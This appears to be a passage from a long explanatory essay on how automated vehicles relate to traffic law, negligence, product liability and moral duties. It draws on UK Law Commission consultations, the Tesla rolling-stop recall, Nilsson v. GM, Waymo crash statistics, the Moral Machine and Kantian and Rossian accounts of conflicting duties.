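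The duty not to obstruct traffic must also rank below the duty to leave the cyclist enough clearance, however long the car has waited. If oncoming traffic is continuous, crossing into the other lane would cause a collision, so the car can only wait or squeeze past. If the duty not to obstruct ranked higher, the car would pass half a metre from the cyclist once the drivers behind had waited long enough.

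The repairs describe the same movement differently. If the rule about the line has an exception, the car crosses lawfully and the measure records no violation. Ranking another rule above it means that the car breaks the rule about the line for four seconds to keep the higher one. The exception is more accurate where the law contains it, as in Britain. Where the law does not, writing the exception into the software would hide a breach that the ranking would at least record. But a planner that uses the ranking is programmed to break the law, which in Germany would also bypass the technical supervisor's decision.

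### The kerb, the speed limit and the crowd

In a consultation that began in 2018, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart asked the public whether an automated vehicle should ever be programmed to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. They later published an analysis of the answers. The respondents were mostly organisations and individuals with an interest in the subject, so the totals don't measure general public opinion.

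Of the 124 respondents who answered the question about the pavement, 56% expressly supported letting the car mount it to make way for an emergency vehicle, 52% to avoid a collision and 37% to keep traffic moving. Supporters mostly argued that the car should have the same options as a human driver. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, pointed out that the public already accepts a hierarchy of rules, in which a driver may use an empty pavement to avoid a child in the road.

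Opponents doubted that a car could judge the pavement well enough to mount it safely. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, expected swerving to be the best response only in extremely rare cases on urban roads with a 30 mph limit. It added that pedestrians could emerge from buildings or gardens outside the sensors' view. That is a strong argument against swerving at speed, but a much weaker one against creeping onto an empty kerb to let an ambulance pass. One transport association suggested a limit of about 5 km/h for doing so.

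The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales also asked whether a developer could program a car never to mount the pavement, even to avoid a person in the road. A developer might reason that the car should simply brake rather than endanger innocent people on the pavement. Against this, the commissions cited a UN resolution under which automated vehicles should try to tolerate other people's errors safely.

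The question about speed was based on national police guidelines, under which officers should normally issue a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. About half of the 123 respondents thought automated vehicles should never speed, and about half would allow it within this tolerance in some circumstances. In a separate poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 85% would allow speeding for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops and 68% to keep traffic flowing.

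The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road safety charity, replied that the tolerance exists because measuring equipment is imprecise and police concentrate on serious offences. The Crown Prosecution Service agreed that the tolerance concerns enforcement and gives nobody permission to drive faster. There is little reason to give a car that measures its speed accurately an allowance meant for inaccurate speedometers. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that manufacturers would compete to use the whole tolerance, making 35 mph the new limit in practice.

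Five miles per hour makes a large difference in an emergency. With the half-second delay and dry-road braking from the first section, a car travelling at 30 mph stops in about 19.6 metres. At that point, a car that began at 35 mph is still doing about 20 mph. Supporters of the tolerance reply that a slow car among faster ones is also dangerous. Transport Canada, Canada's transport department, noted research linking speed differences between vehicles to collisions. This argument is stronger on a motorway than on the street with the van, where pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk.

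The question of whether a car may edge through pedestrians provoked the strongest reactions, and one respondent called it a "crazy question". Of 125 who answered, about 60 were firmly opposed and about 30 argued for it, mostly with safeguards. Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact, argued that a car must pose some credible threat or it will never make progress, because people who learn that it always stops will always step in front of it. Others wanted a warning sound, a route around crowds, or a human to take over.

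Fox's argument explains why edging forward can work, but it does not justify programming the car to accept a chance of hitting someone. A slow advance that stops before contact may be enough to make people move, at least until they learn that the car will always stop. The car must also recognise when it should not move at all, as in the commissions' example of pedestrians standing around an injured person in the road.

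After reading the responses, the commissions did not answer yes or no to any of the three questions. They concluded that it was impossible to write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could discuss how existing rules apply to automated vehicles, including when a car may cross white lines or mount the pavement. They modelled the forum on a working group in Singapore, whose published guidance ranks safety above traffic flow and discusses crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car.

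The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022) recommended new laws for automated vehicles in their final report, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act tolerates occasional infractions but doesn't specify whether a developer may plan them.

### The slow Google car and Tesla's rolling stops

In two American cases, companies got this balance wrong in opposite directions. In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped the Google car from the first section, which was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The officer spoke to the people in the car about impeding traffic but did not issue a ticket.

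The Californian rule that Prakken quotes allows slow driving if it is necessary for safe operation, because of a gradient, or to comply with the law. Google could have argued that an experimental car needed to go slowly to be safe. But a general policy of caution does not show that 24 mph was necessary on that road at that moment, and the car could also have pulled over to let the queue behind it pass. The roadside conversation did not settle whether the car was driving lawfully.

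In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software could let them roll through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software did this only if visibility was good, the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but removed it with a software update after meetings with NHTSA.

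Tesla had in effect written its own exception to the stop rule. Many human drivers do the same, and about one vehicle in ten failed to stop properly in the recordings of German junctions described earlier. But the law on stop signs has no exception for a junction that looks empty, partly because drivers overlook people. The recall suggests that a regulator may treat a deliberate breach as a safety defect before anyone is hurt. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because the recalled system was Level 2, with a human responsible for supervising it, and no court ruled on the matter.

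Companies have since spoken more openly about assertive driving. In 2025 Waymo's managers said they had made its robotaxis more assertive because very passive cars struggled in busy city traffic. An assertive car can still obey the law, for example by taking its turn at a junction promptly. In October 2025 Tesla reintroduced a driving profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes, and some users reported that it exceeded speed limits. NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla and that the human behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law, which cannot apply to a car with no one behind the wheel.

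### Should a fleet be programmed to break the law?

Prakken argues for a "rule-guided" car, for which the law is one influence among several. His examples include passing the stationary vehicle and slightly exceeding the speed limit in a queue of cars that are all a few miles per hour over it. A car that did neither would obey the letter of the rules but might make traffic less smooth and, in some cases, less safe.

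Prakken's account of Dutch law suggests that a self-driving car would seldom need to break the law for a good reason, because legal exceptions and the defence of necessity already cover many moral reasons for departing from a traffic rule. He thinks that the legal and ethical requirements for cars are almost the same, since both serve safe and efficient traffic. The remaining breaches are mostly minor ones for convenience, such as speeding to keep up with traffic, and these are the hardest to defend.

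Opponents of programmed violations think the difference between a driver and a manufacturer matters. When a human speeds, police can judge that one choice afterwards and decide whether to be lenient. A manufacturer that programs its cars to speed makes the choice for the whole fleet and, in effect, grants itself that leniency in advance. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety added that a manufacturer could hardly escape liability after a collision if it had deliberately programmed the car to break the law.

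A ban on planned breaches holds the car to a stricter standard than the drivers around it, and supporters of parity between humans and machines can object to that. But a stricter standard may be reasonable for a company that has months to consider the decision and lawyers to advise it. The more serious objection is that obeying one rule strictly can break another, as when the car stays behind the broken-down van and blocks the road. The Metropolitan Police recommended programming the vehicle to obey all relevant law and leaving any deviation to the person in charge. When nobody is in the front seat, this works only if someone elsewhere can decide, as Germany's technical supervisor does.

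Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. They argue that regulation should set the priorities affecting safety and liability, after public debate, and that developers could then fill in the rest. This seems a good solution for the van, because a legislature can write an exception for stationary vehicles, so the car need not break the law. It helps less with speeding in a queue, because a general exception for keeping up with other traffic would let the fastest drivers set the limit.

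## How can a car owe reasonable care?

A car can obey every rule its engineers encoded and still injure someone through careless driving, because no legislature has listed everything a careful driver does. Civil law covers the rest with the duty of care, a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others.

Suppose the van leaves only 12 metres of road in clear view, and the driverless car lawfully goes round it at 40 km/h. A woman steps out from behind the van, just short of the pedestrian crossing, so the duty to give way there doesn't cover her. The car brakes half a second later, hits her at about 24 km/h and breaks her leg. At 34 km/h, it would have stopped in time. If her country has no rule like the Dutch one, which requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, the car has broken no specific rule, and she has to show that 40 km/h was careless.

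### Negligence without a driver

She would sue a human driver for negligence. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) puts the duty of care first among the things a claimant must prove, but adds that it is rarely in dispute, because the common law has long held that drivers owe care to other road users. She would then have to prove that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused her injury.

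A driver's actual abilities hardly affect the standard of reasonable care. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one, although she was doing her best. This makes negligence easier to apply to a machine, since a court can judge the driving without examining the driver's mind. But in *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), the same court excused a lorry driver who crashed into a shop because of an illness he didn't know he had. A company might compare an undiscovered software fault to that illness, although the comparison is weak because the company wrote and tested the software. If a court accepted it, someone injured by the car would have no claim in negligence for errors that nobody had foreseen.

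It is harder to say who was careless. A human driver is careless at the scene, seconds before the collision. The people who shaped how the driverless car chooses its speed worked months earlier and never saw the van. They may have worked carefully and still produced a system that passes vans too fast. The woman can argue that the company designed the car carelessly or that the car drove carelessly, and she may win one argument and lose the other.

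Courts have already loosened the link between liability and blame in road accidents. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes a 1984 report by the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, which found that the fault requirement had "lost a great deal of [its] original meaning" in such cases. Judges often find drivers negligent for brief lapses that most drivers commit from time to time. The human standard, if applied to a machine, would therefore be stricter than the phrase "reasonable person" suggests.

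### Nilsson v. General Motors

In January 2018, a motorcyclist named Oscar Nilsson filed a complaint arguing that a car had driven carelessly. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey 2019) describes it as probably the first US court filing to accuse a robot of operating itself negligently.

The crash happened in December 2017 on a three-lane, one-way street in San Francisco. A Chevrolet Bolt from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was driving itself at 12 mph in the centre lane, with a test driver on board. It began to merge into a gap on its left, but a minivan ahead slowed, the gap shrank, and the car returned to the centre lane. Nilsson had been riding at about 17 mph between two lanes of traffic, a common practice in California, and had moved into the space the car was leaving. They collided, and he injured his neck and shoulder.

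Nilsson and GM disagreed about who had moved into whom. Nilsson's complaint, as quoted by his lawyers at Lemberg Law, alleged that the car had cleared the lane and then "suddenly veered back" into it. According to Carrier Management (2018), GM told regulators that Nilsson moved into the lane while the car was re-centring itself, and that he glanced off its side. In their report, police blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it was unsafe, though his lawyer said he received no citation. In its account, GM disputed who had driven badly and did not raise the question of whether a car can be negligent.

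Casey describes the claim as one against the car itself, while noting that Nilsson sued GM. The complaint is worded more cautiously. Nilsson alleged that GM owed him a duty of care in having its vehicle obey traffic laws, and that GM breached this duty because the vehicle "drove in such a negligent manner". He therefore attributed the careless driving to the car but the duty to GM. In the notation used earlier, this duty is O(GM, Nilsson, the car drives carefully), so his claim didn't depend on the car owing a duty to anyone.

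With this wording, Nilsson did not have to identify a faulty line of code or a careless engineer. But the wording left unexplained why the car's bad driving would be GM's breach if a car, unlike a careless employee, cannot commit a wrong. No judge had to resolve this, because the parties told the court at the end of May 2018 that they had settled, on undisclosed terms.

A much larger case in 2025 didn't supply the missing step either, because a human was responsible for the driving. AI Standard of Care's *Autonomous Vehicles* summarises *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a driver in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and looked away from the road. The car killed one pedestrian and seriously injured another. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and set damages at $329 million, including $200 million in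 punitive damages. The verdict does suggest that jurors can measure a company's fault and a driver's on the same scale.

### Was the car a defective product?

Most legal scholars expected people like Nilsson to rely on product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective product. In Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith explained that the key word is "negligence" for drivers and "defect" for products. With a driverless car, however, the defect may lie in the vehicle's decisions.

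In many US states, the woman would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. She could propose software that slows down beside any vehicle hiding a crossing. US lawyers often weigh such a precaution with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which omitting the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose slowing down delays a passenger by three seconds, worth about 1.7 cents at $20 an hour, and a serious injury costs $1 million. Slowing down is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one such injury in 60 million passes. A fleet operator can make this calculation, which a human driver never does.

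The formula seems to favour her, but she has to supply the probability. The company might reply that slowing for every van leads to more rear-end collisions, and she would need engineers, simulations and internal data to answer. For a broken leg, the experts could cost more than she would recover in damages. Casey points out that claims about design require proof of fault in practice, even though product liability has a reputation for being "strict", meaning that fault doesn't matter.

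A new EU directive on product liability, Directive 2024/2853, eases this burden for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the software remains under its control. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely.

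In an EU country, the woman could therefore ask for the car's logs to support her claim. The court must still decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and so whether 40 km/h was too fast. Cars that reached the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive, so two identical taxis in one fleet could fall under different laws.

### Letting the crash speak for itself

Casey thinks ordinary negligence law is adequate without any of this, because a court can infer carelessness from the circumstances. His model is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The victim didn't have to show who had mishandled it, since barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Casey would treat a car's opaque software like the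 inside of the warehouse. If the injured person's own negligence was not the sole cause, the company would have to produce evidence that clears it or risk losing. In most US states jurors may draw this inference, and in a few they must, unless the defendant rebuts it.

The approach works well when a driverless car hits a stationary vehicle at a red light. It helps the woman less. Careful drivers sometimes hit people who step out from behind vans, so the collision alone doesn't establish much. The logs would be more important evidence, particularly of the car's speed and whether its software had registered the hidden crossing.

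### The computer driver

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose a legal fiction that supplies the step missing from Nilsson's complaint. The law would recognise a "computer driver", which would be negligent whenever its behaviour "failed to imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence. In *Law-Following AI*'s terms, the proposal applies the fiction of treating a car as a human driver to the duty of care.

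*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) presents negligence as the better fit for everyday mishaps and keeps product liability for its more usual role. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, add a constitutional reason. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. They argue that treating the computer only as equipment under the law could shift responsibility for liability from the states to the federal government.

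Under this approach, the woman has to prove that an attentive human would have passed the van more slowly, and that a slower car would have missed her or hurt her less. A driving instructor's testimony and a video might be enough. She doesn't need the source code, and it doesn't matter whether the engineers were careful.

The approach also gives a plausible answer for the Cruise crash of October 2023. Kropka's *“Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits* describes the robotaxi as braking but unable to avoid a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. If an attentive human could not have avoided her either, the robotaxi was not negligent in hitting her. But a human who had just hit someone would not have pulled away before finding out where she was, so the robotaxi was negligent in dragging her, whatever software error caused it.

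The human comparison can also set the standard too low. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Arizona at night. The local police chief said she "came from the shadows right into the roadway", and thought no human could have reacted in time. Casey objects that the car had lidar and radar, which don't depend on daylight. US crash investigators later found that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

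On the street with the van, the car's lidar might detect the woman's feet beneath the chassis when a human driver would have seen nothing. It seems reasonable to expect a car to use the equipment it has. A claim for defective design could cover the cases in which a human driver could have done no better.

### Paying without fault

In Germany and the UK, most victims do not have to make these arguments. The keeper of a car in Germany is liable without fault, so the woman has to show only that the operation of the car injured her, and she can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Her own carelessness in stepping out can reduce the payment, but normally not if she were under ten.

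In Britain, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Act covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, so the insurer can't avoid paying just by pointing out that she stepped into the road. But the word "caused" leaves room for argument. If she jumps in front of a car that is driving perfectly, one can argue either that the car caused the injury because it struck her, or that she caused it herself. A court that chose the second view would be judging the car's driving.

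Fault also becomes relevant when a British court reduces an injured person's compensation because she was careless. Under the Act, the court must make the same reduction as if she had sued someone other than the insurer or the owner, so it has to imagine a defendant whose fault it can compare with hers.

| Route | What the woman must prove | Who pays | What may reduce or defeat her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
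| Negligent design | The company took too little care in designing or testing the car, and this caused her injury | The company | The engineers were careful; her own carelessness |
| Product liability, United States | Usually, a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the injury | The manufacturer | The alternative creates other risks; in many states, her own carelessness |
| Product liability, new EU directive | A defect, damage and a causal link, with presumptions in some cases | The manufacturer | The company rebuts the presumption; her own carelessness |
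| Computer driver | An attentive human would have driven more safely, and this would have helped her | The manufacturer | A human would have hit her too; her own carelessness |
| Keeper's liability, Germany | The car injured her while in operation | The keeper and its insurer | Force majeure; her own carelessness |
| Insurer's liability, Britain | An insured car that the law recognises as automated caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer | Dispute over causation; her own carelessness |

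Strict liability gets an injured person paid sooner, but it doesn't establish that anyone owed her careful driving. A keeper who compensates her may have breached no duty. The question of careful driving comes up later, when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer and has to prove negligence or a defect.

### How careful is "careful and competent"?

Regulators have tried to describe the human driver whom a self-driving car must match. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must require these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and ministers may set a higher standard. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, contains the latest draft of the principles, which keeps to the minimum. Ministers argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable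 way, and that inventing one would delay the safety benefits. The draft UN regulation that countries adopted a week later sets almost the same standard.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was unambitious for a machine with better sensors than a person. The government replied that such drivers are safer than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

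Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a car should behave. It should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, adapt to the road and the weather, and take particular care around people most at risk in a collision. It should also predict "potential or existing hazards", so merely reacting quickly when the woman appears would not be enough. The public could comment on the draft until 9 September, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government expects a final statement in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles guide the authorisation of vehicles and don't decide civil claims, though an insurer suing a manufacturer might well cite them.

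The draft sets no numerical target. The government expects too few driverless miles in Britain over the next few years to support statistically sound conclusions, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. For one type of system, the Dutch vehicle authority describes the careful driver more concretely, as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

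UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, includes guidance with a numerical model of how a competent and careful driver reacts when another vehicle cuts in. The driver notices the risk once that vehicle is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate it and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided.

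The model's drafters had motorways in mind, where pedestrians are banned, but the model can also be applied to the street with the van. At 40 km/h, the driver it describes would travel nearly 13 metres before braking and would hit the woman without having slowed down. The company could therefore claim that its car, which hit her at 24 km/h, did better than a careful human.

That comparison starts too late, when she appears. To stop within 12 metres, the model driver would have to pass the van at about 23 km/h or less. A careful human who knew this would not have been driving at 40 km/h.

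The driverless car could stop within the same distance from 34 km/h, because it reacts faster. If reasonable care means driving as a careful human would, the car should slow to 23 km/h, but if it means protecting the woman as well as a careful human would, 34 is enough, provided the brakes and sensors perform as expected. The second interpretation makes more sense, since her safety is the reason for the duty, but it relies on the company's figures for its own car being right.

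### Does a good average discharge the duty?

An operator might answer the woman's claim by pointing out that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The evidence for this is strongest for Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded IIHS, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

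Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report minor scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers filtered the reports to make the comparison with human drivers fair. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. Then they kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They counted airbag deployments, but not complaints of pain from people who then left the scene. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate, it would have had about 200. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

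Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. They cover about 221 million driverless miles to March 2026, and show 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three when 50 were expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. In December 2025, Waymo reported 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

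Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they measure carelessness only indirectly. Insurance claims are a more direct measure because they usually depend on somebody's liability. The UK government cites research using data from Waymo that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

The human benchmark is also an average, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons "risk masking important differences" between drivers and conditions. IIHS criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo's results are impressive, but only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for its competitors.

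Even a perfect comparison would not settle the woman's claim. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message is liable even after thirty years without a crash. As Cardozo held in *Palsgraf*, negligence is a wrong to a particular person. A company owes care to each person whom its cars foreseeably endanger, and it doesn't fulfil that duty to one pedestrian by keeping others safe.

A driverless fleet can also lower the average injury rate while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet would instead injure 10 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 60%, but pedestrian injuries rise by half. Koopman and Widen therefore treat a better average as only one of several conditions for an acceptably safe car. They also require that the car avoid negligent driving and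 that its makers limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable people. Under the British draft, risk should similarly not increase disproportionately for any one group of road users.

Supporters of a more lenient rule reply that liability could delay a technology that saves lives. Some have proposed a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from claims once their cars are safe enough overall. Casey calls a blanket version fatally flawed. A fleet that causes 80% fewer injuries should also face far fewer claims than the drivers it replaces, which weakens the argument about delay. The argument is stronger for very large punitive awards, which could threaten a company whose cars are making the streets safer.

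The average does matter when a company decides whether to release its software. Suppose an update would prevent thirty injuries a year but introduce an error that causes three new ones, and the engineers can't yet remove the error without losing the benefit. Releasing the update may well be reasonable, so the three people injured by the error would probably lose a claim for negligent design. Under the computer-driver approach, they could still recover damages if an attentive human would not have hit them. That seems fairer, since the company can release the update but has to compensate the people who are worse off because of it.

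## Does the car have moral duties beyond the law?

A company whose cars obey every traffic rule, and which compensates everyone they injure, still faces choices that the law leaves open. In many places the law sets a minimum gap for passing a cyclist, but a designer has to decide how much more room to give the cyclist when an oncoming car is close on the other side. In a rare emergency, every path the car can still take may injure somebody. Even if a machine cannot owe anyone anything, its designers have to decide in advance how it will act in both situations.

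### What millions of people would choose

Public debate has concentrated on emergencies, largely because of the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. It asked visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. They chose between two pictured outcomes, such as staying on course and killing three pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers. The researchers varied how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Most also favoured women over men, the fit over the overweight and people of high status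 over those of low status, with some variation between cultures.

An engineer could program a car to follow these averages. Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, objects that the preferences for humans and for more lives are mostly banal, and that the preferences for high status or a particular body type are wrong, because a car that acted on them would not respect people as equals. The formula O(a, b, p) makes the objection more precise. The car owes the duty not to hit a pedestrian to that pedestrian, whereas the survey records what strangers think of him. If 60% of them would rather the car hit an overweight man than a thin one, the overweight man still has his full claim against the car.

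*Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* adds that statistical learning can at most imitate how the majority behaves. The Moral Machine website's format also affected the answers, since visitors had to choose which of two groups to spare. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both groups equally in 2020, most people chose it for characteristics such as sex and status. A legislature can still use surveys to learn which rules the public would find intolerable, but surveys don't establish what anyone owes a person in the road.

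### Enforceable duties first

Wright's alternative comes from Immanuel Kant, who divided moral duties into two kinds. Others may rightfully force a person to fulfil a duty of right, such as keeping a contract, but not a duty of virtue, such as being generous, because people reasonably disagree about what a duty of virtue requires in a particular case. Wright argues that a machine must be "rightful", meaning that it fulfils the enforceable duties, before anyone tries to make it ethical.

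This order suits machines because duties of right are more precise. A statute on helping at a crash, for example, is easier to interpret than the general duty to help others. Duties of right also concern only outward behaviour. Someone who keeps a contract purely for fear of being sued has still kept it, so a car can comply without having any motive. And a machine that keeps to enforceable duties doesn't impose its maker's contested ideals on people who never agreed to them.

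Wright tests the idea on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five people or turn and kill one, and about 90% of people say they would turn. In a later version, a bystander on a footbridge can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path, and about 90% say they would not push him. Foot explained the difference by ranking duties not to harm above duties to help. Wright argues that the large man has an enforceable right not to die for the benefit of others, and that this right takes priority over the bystander's merely ethical duty to save the five.

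The driver has a harder problem because enforceable duties conflict. A driver already has a legal duty to drive safely, so staying on course is more than doing nothing. Turning seems rational because it violates fewer people's rights. But Wright points out that justice usually forbids violating one person's rights for the greater good, so the person killed by the turn could still complain.

Kant held that a system of enforceable duties must be consistent, and Wright treats this as a requirement on lawmakers. Enforcing contradictory duties would be arbitrary coercion, so a legislature or court has to decide which duty applies. A manufacturer has no authority to make that decision. Countries may decide differently, as long as each decision respects everyone's equal freedom.

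This account of who should decide is convincing, but it gives engineers little help until somebody has decided. The software will do something when the brakes fail, whether or not parliament has legislated. Putting enforceable duties first also does not settle how a car should choose between two lawful distances from a cyclist.

### The Deontic Machine

Until lawmakers resolve a conflict, a car or an engineer needs some way to reason about it. Kulicki and Trypuz (2019), in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties*, propose a "Deontic Machine" to control or assess a self-driving car in such cases. It combines a many-valued logic of norms with W. D. Ross's moral theory. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises and not injuring others. Each is a prima facie duty, which one ought to fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. An outweighed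 duty still has force, so someone who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident acts rightly but should make it up to the person they let down.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of the car, which can miss her only by crossing the solid line into an empty lane. The duty not to injure requires the car to cross, but the traffic rule, taken without exceptions, forbids it. In *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020) describe three ways Kulicki and Trypuz's earlier logics combine such verdicts, and add a fourth, "realistic" one.

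| View | Combined verdict on crossing | Consequence for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Forbidden | It stays in its lane and may hit her |
| Optimistic | Obligatory | It crosses |
| Neutral | Conflicting, and treated as neutral | Either choice is acceptable |
| Realistic | Conflicting, unless one source of norms ranks above the other | It crosses if the duty not to injure ranks higher |

The pessimistic view gives the wrong answer here. The optimistic view gives the right one, but for a bad reason, since it makes an action obligatory whenever some duty supports it. On that view, if the company had promised a passenger to arrive by nine, the car would be obliged to run a red light to keep the promise. Glavaničová and Pascucci object that the neutral view treats the conflict like a choice that doesn't matter, such as whether to go for a walk. An engineer who sees "neutral" in a test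 report has no reason to change anything, whereas "conflicting" shows that the instructions need work.

Ranking whole sources of duty is still a crude method. If morality always outranks the traffic code, then the promise to the passenger also outranks the duty to stop at a red light. Ross thought that people have to weigh duties by judgement in each case, without a fixed ranking, but software cannot use this method.

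The ranking also doesn't help if someone is standing in the other lane. The duty not to injure then requires the car to cross the line to avoid the cyclist, but also forbids crossing because of the person on the other side. Both requirements come from the same source, so the ranking can't decide between them. The logic detects this conflict but doesn't supply a rule for resolving it. Glavaničová and Pascucci conclude that somebody must revise the source or add a rule for conflicts within it.

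### May the car shift the harm onto someone else?

Criminal courts dealt with conflicts of this kind long before engineers did, so Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, starts from the principles that English and American courts apply to hard choices in other emergencies. Necessity may justify crossing a line on the road, but courts have been much less willing to let it justify killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a dying cabin boy for food, although they would probably have starved otherwise.

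German law allows a person to harm one interest to avert a danger to another that substantially outweighs it. Many criminal lawyers read this as a limited duty of solidarity rather than a rule for minimising total harm. The duty requires a homeowner to accept a broken fence if a car must hit it to avoid a child, but it doesn't require anyone to accept being killed so that others survive.

Suppose the brakes fail and the car can save its only passenger by mounting the pavement, where it will kill a pedestrian. On this reading it must not do so, because the pedestrian has no part in the danger and her life counts for no less than the passenger's. The same holds if the car is carrying four passengers, because the number of lives saved doesn't decide the question. If ten adults run recklessly into the road and the car can miss them only by hitting an elderly cyclist at the edge, it should brake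 as hard as it can and not hit the cyclist, because someone who creates a danger has to bear more of its consequences than someone who doesn't.

It is hard to accept that ten people may die when only one would have died otherwise. Defenders of minimising deaths can add that a programmer, unlike a sailor in a lifeboat, doesn't know who the victims will be. If a rule lowers everyone's chance of being killed, everyone has a reason to agree to it beforehand. This argument works only if people face the dangers in similar proportions. Someone who walks everywhere and never takes a taxi may be worse off under a rule that cars must swerve onto the pavement whenever they carry more people than they would hit.

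*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of Wright's argument, gives another reason for being strict with machines. Kant thought that killing an innocent person to save one's own life is wrong, but that the state cannot usefully punish it, because no threat deters someone who otherwise faces certain death. The paper notes that a machine that isn't a person cannot plead necessity or self-defence. And the programmer who chose its response wasn't in danger.

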